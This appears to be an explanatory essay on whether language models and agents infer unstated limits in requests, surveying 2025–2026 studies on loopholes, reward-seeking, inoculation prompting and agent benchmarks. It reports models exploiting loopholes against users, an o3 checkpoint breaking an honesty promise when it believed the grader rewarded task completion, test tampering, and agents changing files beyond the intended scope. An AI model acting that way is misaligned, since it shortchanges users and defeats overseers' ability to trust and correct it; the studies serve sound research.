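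Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct exploited the loophole by giving away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. Gemini-2.0-Flash also exploited it, and both models did so even with 10,000 objects in stock. Most of the other models, including Claude-3.7-Sonnet and GPT-4o, tended to give more than one. When the researchers asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, Llama and Gemini answered correctly every time.

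That check shows that the models could recover the intended meaning. It doesn't quite show that they did so while deciding what to give, because the separate question left out the instruction to keep as many objects as possible. Llama's written reasoning provides some evidence that it did. In one trial with pencils, Llama wrote that "some" is ambiguous and usually implies a small, unspecified quantity. It chose to give one pencil, reasoning that this would satisfy the request while giving away the fewest. Choi and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not faithfully explain what a model does.

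They also tested sentences in which "and" and "or" can be grouped in two ways. In one card game, a card earns 10 points if it "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 otherwise. The model draws a black, heart-shaped card with an H. This card earns 10 points if the H is enough by itself, but 90 if the card must also be diamond-shaped. Each rule appeared again with the points swapped, so a model that always grouped the words the same way would average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

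| Model | Average score in the card game |
|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 69.8 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o | 55.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 51.4 |

Every model's score except Llama's differs significantly from 50, though even Claude was far from exploiting every loophole. In its written reasoning about the heart-shaped card, Claude first concluded that it had earned 10 points. Because the prompt told it to get as many points as it could, it then looked for a valid interpretation worth 90 and argued for that one.

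The evidence about intent is weaker here. The researchers asked the models which score the opponent would prefer, not what the rule meant. In a parallel scenario about tax law, several of the larger models also chose lower payments, but they often said that the government would want people to pay less. Some cited the theory that high rates can reduce revenue. If the models inferred that the government wanted lower payments, choosing them was hardly exploiting a loophole.

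Choi and colleagues also used 36 stories from the research on people. In one, a worker asked to put "some paper" in the printer can add a single sheet. The models that had exploited "some" tended to choose loopholes here too. But the rank of the person asking had no consistent effect, and in the earlier scenario the models were no more generous with cheap objects than with expensive ones. These models seem to have understood requests well enough to use loopholes, but showed little sign of being influenced by the social consequences that make people prefer a loophole to a refusal. They answered each question separately and were not shown how anyone reacted.

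All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also supplied the conflicting goal in their prompt. A model that gave away one ring shortchanged the user but served whoever had told it to keep the rings. Companies that deploy language models routinely give them instructions that users can't see, so this kind of conflict could arise in practice.

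### Rewards that agents read and rewards that train them

A listener's aims have to come from somewhere, and for a machine they come largely from training. The reward has a different role there from the one it has in inverse reward design. Alice's robot reads her reward function much as the courier reads a note, and asks why she wrote it. In reinforcement learning, the reward instead changes the agent. A simple version of the update is

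$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, r(\xi)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\xi),$$

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the agent's behaviour, η is the size of the step, and $r(\xi)$ is the reward for the route it has just taken. The gradient gives the direction in which to change θ to make that route more likely, and a larger reward means a larger change. The agent never has to see the reward function, let alone ask what its designer had in mind.

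Suppose Alice trains a robot in this way in her world of grass and dirt. No update involves lava, so what the robot does when it meets lava depends on how the habits it learned elsewhere carry over. The robot that reads her proxy doesn't know what she thinks of lava either, but it can represent that uncertainty and plan around it, whereas the trained robot may not represent the question at all. Alice could combine the two methods by first inferring a cautious reward and then training the robot on it, but her training procedure would make the inference, and the robot might never learn to make it itself.

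Training can also produce an agent that does think about the reward, but treats it as something to obtain rather than as evidence of what anyone wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores its outputs. In training, such a model usually behaves like one that does what its developers intend, because the grader mostly rewards what they intend. The boat's points and its progress in the race coincided in the same way, but here the developers are the ones who can't tell from the model's behaviour whether it has learned to pursue the reward or what they intend.

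To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents and compared how the copies behaved. One set implied that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve the statement or realise it was being tested.

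They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. So the late version's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it thought the company's leaders wanted the opposite.

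Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. Preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86.

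The absolute rates may be misleading. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. The released o3 also had further training, so these figures don't describe the product people used. But the gap between the two copies is hard to explain unless beliefs about the grader influenced the choice.

A model like this could be very good at inferring implied prohibitions. In one transcript the researchers selected, a user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the request show that the grader rewards even ones. The model understands what the user wants but disregards the request to satisfy the grader. If the dispatcher's courier worked this way, he would stay out of the garden when he expected somebody to check his route.

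#### Changing the instruction

A model can learn different things from the same reward, depending on the instruction it was given. Suppose it tampers with a programming test to pass it, and the grader doesn't notice. If the model was told to write a working program, the reward reinforces doing something other than what the user asked, but if it was told to make the test pass by any means, tampering follows the instruction. In inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Tan, MacDiarmid and their respective colleagues studied in 2025, trainers include the second kind of instruction during training and leave it out when they put the model to use, hoping that the tampering will stop without it.

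The wording matters because rewarded cheating can affect other behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that training on open cheating makes models misbehave in unrelated situations, as they come to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task. They describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that narrows the gap between what trainers ask for and what they reward but can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

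Inverse reward design also holds that a reward means little without its context, but its agent uses the context to reason about the designer. Inoculation prompting changes the context so that training produces a better habit, whether or not the model reasons about anyone. It may even help with some tricks the trainers didn't anticipate, since "by any means" covers those too. But the trainers have to suspect that the grader has gaps, or they would have no reason to add the sentence.

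### Faithful to an indifferent speaker

A listener who fully shares the speaker's aims can still do harm, because the speaker may not care what happens to other people. Suppose the dispatcher has watched couriers trample the neighbour's flowerbeds for months and still says only "go to the depot". A courier who infers that she doesn't mind is probably right, and if he cares only about her wishes, he will trample the flowerbeds too. Risk-averse planning doesn't protect them if every reward function he considers plausible ignores them, and asking her would only confirm that she doesn't mind. In inverse reward design, the true reward is whatever the designer wants, so a perfect inference would include her indifference. To take the neighbour into account, the courier needs a concern for him, or a rule against trespassing, that doesn't depend on what the dispatcher wants. Neither kind of model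 lets him infer one from her instruction, because the neighbour had no part in choosing it.

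## How well language models infer unstated limits

The listeners in the formal models interpret requests using equations that describe the speaker. Language models learn how people use requests from large amounts of text and further training, without being given a list of alternatives or a value for β. Researchers can still test whether language models' responses match those the equations give for a good listener, and several groups did so in 2026. Most of the models they tested now have newer successors, so the patterns in the results are more informative than the exact rates.

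### Careful and careless speakers

In the rational speech act model, how much a listener reads into an omission depends on how reliably he thinks the speaker chooses her words. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., 2026) tested this with a block-building game, Build What I Mean. A speaker might ask for a stack of three blue blocks and then for a stack of "two blocks" next to it. She hasn't said what colour the second stack should be, but most people would assume she meant blue again.

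Two speakers each gave 20 instructions per session, of which eight were complete and 12 left something out. Pragmatic Pia left something out only when this kind of inference gave the right answer, while for Literal Lisa it was right for only four of the 12 incomplete instructions. After each instruction, the model received the structure the speaker had intended, so it could learn how far to trust her.

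With Pia, GPT-5.1 made the expected inference 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%. In the first experiment, the models also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. For incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's 0.28 lower and Claude's 0.1 lower. Their confidence in complete instructions was the same for both speakers, so the drop was specific to Lisa's incomplete instructions.

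GPT-5.1 and Gemini also made the expected inference less often with Lisa, in 79% and 70% of cases, while Claude stayed at 92%. Claude's choices weren't necessarily mistakes, because the previous colour may still be the best single guess when several other colours are possible, though a good listener would be much less sure of that guess.

In the second experiment, models gained 10 points for a correct structure and lost 10 for a wrong one. They could ask one question per instruction for a 5-point deduction, and the answer was always correct. Asking therefore guaranteed a net gain of 5 points. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $20p - 10$ points on average, so asking is better when $p$ is below 75%. A model that had learned how the two speakers behaved would question Lisa whenever she left something out and never question Pia.

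| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

The scores in the last column follow from the other averages. A builder who made no mistakes and knew both speakers from the start would score 340. Gemini built more accurately than GPT-5.1 but lost so many points by asking questions that it scored lower overall.

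People adjusted more than the models did. In a version where nobody answered the questions, half of the participants still asked at least one. They asked about 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's. When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, all the models recognised that Pia was easier to follow, but they also said that Lisa left out more information, when both speakers left out the same amount.

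### Inference or blanket caution

A model that always chooses the cautious option can respect an unstated limit without inferring it. The Lavaland experiments couldn't have detected this, because they counted only the runs that touched lava. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 14 models on 100 everyday scenarios, each presented both with and without a hidden constraint.

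One well-known question of this kind is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models' answers recommend walking because the car wash is close, and fail to account for the need to have the car there. A version without this constraint might have the person going only to buy a gift card, so walking would be fine. A model whose answer is always "drive" gets the first version right and the second wrong.

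| Pattern | Models | Accuracy with the constraint | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies absent constraints | Llama-4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3.5-27B, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | 79–93% | 51–78% |
| Balanced | DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4.2, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B | 76–88% | 76–84% |
| Misses present constraints | GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B | 69–77% | 87% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on the version with the constraint, 89% to 82%, but lower on the version without it, 60% to 79%. Some of its correct answers on the first version therefore probably came from caution rather than inference, like the robot's decision to stay away from the pot of gold.

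Li and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy of ten of the models with four kinds of prompt: reason step by step, list the preconditions, break down the goal, or imagine the situation without the tempting option. On average, each method raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 points when the constraint was present, and lowered accuracy by about 38 to 46 points when the constraint was absent. The prompts made the models mention the constraint nearly every time, whether or not it applied.

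Turning on the models' extended thinking mode had a similar effect. Accuracy without the constraint fell surprisingly far, to 22% or less in all four models tested, including GPT-5.4. Qwen3-32B graded every answer and might have marked some down just for discussing the constraint, so the test is worth repeating with a different grader.

#### Looking inside two models

To find out why models miss constraints, Li and colleagues first trained a probe on Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. A probe is a simple classifier, used here to predict whether the constraint was present from the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B, which suggests that both models represent the relevant information. However, the two versions of a scenario also differ in wording, and the probe may have partly detected that difference.

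They then used patching, which replaces some of these numbers with numbers from another prompt, in this case a version of the scenario that stated the constraint outright. In Qwen3-14B, patching raised the average odds of the right answer over the tempting one from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. In scenarios without the constraint, the same replacement only changed the odds from about 5 to 1 to about 2 to 1, so it didn't simply make the model cautious. In GPT-OSS-20B, patching made almost no difference.

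The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't always use it in their decisions. That is plausible for these two models, but neither is among the seven that apply constraints that aren't present, and the researchers patched only one layer of each.

Most of these constraints concern what is feasible. If a person walks to a car wash without the car, nobody objects, but the car can't be washed. A model can infer this from how car washes work, without considering what the speaker would mind. The paired design would work just as well for prohibitions, for example by telling a courier in one version that the garden is private and in the other that it is a public park.

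### Agents at work

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) comes closer to testing prohibitions. It tested 16 models on 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. In one type of task, the user asks the model to delete old documents to free up space, but presumably wants to keep active projects and files with no backup. In another, the user asks it to forward an email thread to a new vendor, but wouldn't want the vendor to see internal comments about pricing.

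The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. On average it met 72.7% of the individual requirements in a task, so many of its failures were partial. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest pass rate for avoiding irreversible harm, at 50%, and GPT-5.2-pro had the highest for privacy, at 47.8%.

These rates don't measure how often the models would fail in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter made tasks harder when a model passed them, and discarded any that every leading model passed. The agents also couldn't ask the user anything, so an agent that recognised its uncertainty couldn't resolve it. Many of the requirements were things to do rather than things to avoid. In one task, two people want to share a pair of earphones, and the agent has to switch the sound to mono so that each hears everything.

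The researchers examined 156 partial failures in which the agent could have discovered what it needed to know. Often it hadn't looked. For example, it changed a setting without first checking the calendar. The formal models don't include this search for information. Alice's robot already has lava among its features, whereas a phone agent first has to find out that a file has no backup.

#### When the limits are unclear

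In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could ask questions. They prepared 48 office and computing tasks, each in a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the limits were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

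| Version of the request | Finished the task | Kept within the intended limits | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 5.8% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

Agents nearly always kept within limits that the request stated clearly. When the request left out the goal, they often got stuck, and they asked for it in about a third of runs. When the request left out limits, they could still finish, so they had no obvious reason to pause, and they rarely asked.

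The wording of the requests may explain much of the 4.7% result, which looks like a severe failure to infer prohibitions. In one example, the complete request to schedule a meeting forbids the agent to open protected profiles. The version with missing limits omits this rule and includes an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". It also omits the warnings from the descriptions of the restricted tools. This wording is closer to a dispatcher saying "by any route" than to one saying nothing about the route, so a good listener might well open the profile.

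The ambiguous version is a somewhat fairer test. In the same task, it forbids clearly secret material but describes the profile as necessary for confirming the agent's submission. When cues conflict, the sensible response is to ask. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked then performed as well as it did with complete information, compliance would rise by only four or five points in the two versions with unclear limits, because so few agents had asked.

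#### When mistakes cost more

A listener who is unsure what the speaker wants should be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. The listener can do this by considering the average reward rather than planning for the worst case, because a more harmful possible mistake lowers that average.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this in 69 kinds of task that involve running software systems, such as deleting old branches of code. For each task, they kept the system and the correct action the same and varied the request in how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would spread to shared systems.

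One study ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode in five combinations with different models and turned off the prompts that ask a person to approve each action. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Vague targets caused most of the wrong-target errors. Signs that a mistake would spread barely made the agents less likely to act, which fits neither risk-averse planning nor ordinary averaging.

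The simplest remedy is to state the limits. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports tests of three agents on 128 requests each. With the original wording, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with changes outside the intended scope. With an added statement of scope, none did. The result is encouraging for limits the user has in mind, and a broad enough statement could also cover some means the user never thought of. For example, "Change only this folder" rules out changes elsewhere, but it does not protect against an unanticipated way of damaging the folder itself.

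### Learning when to ask

How often a model asks the user questions seems to depend heavily on the setting. In Build What I Mean, GPT-5.1 rarely asked any, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked often. In the shopping tasks of *EComAgentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 asked the user something in every task, usually at the start, while Opus, Kimi and MiniMax models searched first and asked in only 10% to 20% of tasks. The model versions differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a reason not to treat asking as a fixed trait of a company's models. The harness also matters. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks in one harness and in about 9% to 11% in the other three.

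A good listener also has to know which questions are unnecessary. In *iPrefBench* (2026), an agent can find some of the missing details in the user's history, but only the user can supply the rest. The seven agents tested scored up to 91.6% for carrying out the actions, but none fully succeeded in more than 47.7% of tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks in which the agent should hold back with similar ones in which it should act, so that an agent can't do well by always asking.

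Prompting alone doesn't seem to teach models to ask good clarifying questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training models with separate rewards for knowing when to ask and for asking something useful.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) restores the formal listener. Its assistant uses a language model to keep an explicit set of beliefs about what the user intends. It estimates how much better it could do the task after hearing an answer, and asks only if the expected improvement justifies the question. It completed more tasks with fewer questions than prompted or specially trained models. It also beat a method that picks questions by expected information gain, as Mindermann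 and colleagues' agent does. That method can favour a question whose answer wouldn't change what the assistant does.

### What this means for the formal models

Build What I Mean supports the prediction that listeners read less into the omissions of a careless speaker, at least for GPT-5.1 and Gemini's confidence ratings. The questions concern a separate prediction about how a listener should act on that confidence, and the models did poorly on it. The paired scenarios test whether a model responds to evidence for a constraint at all. The results from software systems concern planning, since an agent could infer the user's wishes well and still act recklessly when unsure.

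In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare what a speaker said with what she would have said if she had meant something else. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on three tests of implied meaning by about 5.4 and 5.5 points. Similar training without the comparison also helped, but less. On two of the tests, the comparison added only 1 to 2 points for the larger model, which is within the margin of error. Comparing alternatives probably helps, but general practice with implied meaning may account for much of the gain.

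Just telling a model to be a pragmatic listener has a less consistent effect. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini build block structures from a speaker model's instructions. When the builder also had a tool for trying out moves, prompting it to consider Grice's maxims raised its progress from 5.8 to 8.7 percentage points with GPT-4.1-mini as the speaker, but only from 7.9 to 8.4 with GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers suggest that the better speaker left less to infer.

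*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found that many language models are better at judging whether an utterance is appropriate than at producing an appropriate one. People showed nearly the opposite pattern in the reference games of Sikos and colleagues, doing better as speakers than as listeners. The tasks differ, but neither result suggests that listening and speaking rely on a single shared model. Under the formal models, one might expect a good listener to be a good speaker, because the listener is built out of a model of the speaker.

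None of these studies tests whether a speaker's silence is evidence only if she was aware of what she left out, which is the prediction that matters most for an unanticipated means. To test it, researchers would have to change what the speaker knew while keeping the request and the means the same, as Bohn and Frank did with people by hiding an object behind a barrier. Researchers could tell a model either that the dispatcher knows about the garden or that she has never heard of it, then ask how likely she is to mind the courier crossing it. With the invented numbers from the courier's first calculation, a good listener would answer 62% if the dispatcher knows about the garden and 80% if she doesn't. A model that gave 80% in both cases would keep the courier out of the garden, but it would not be using her silence as evidence.
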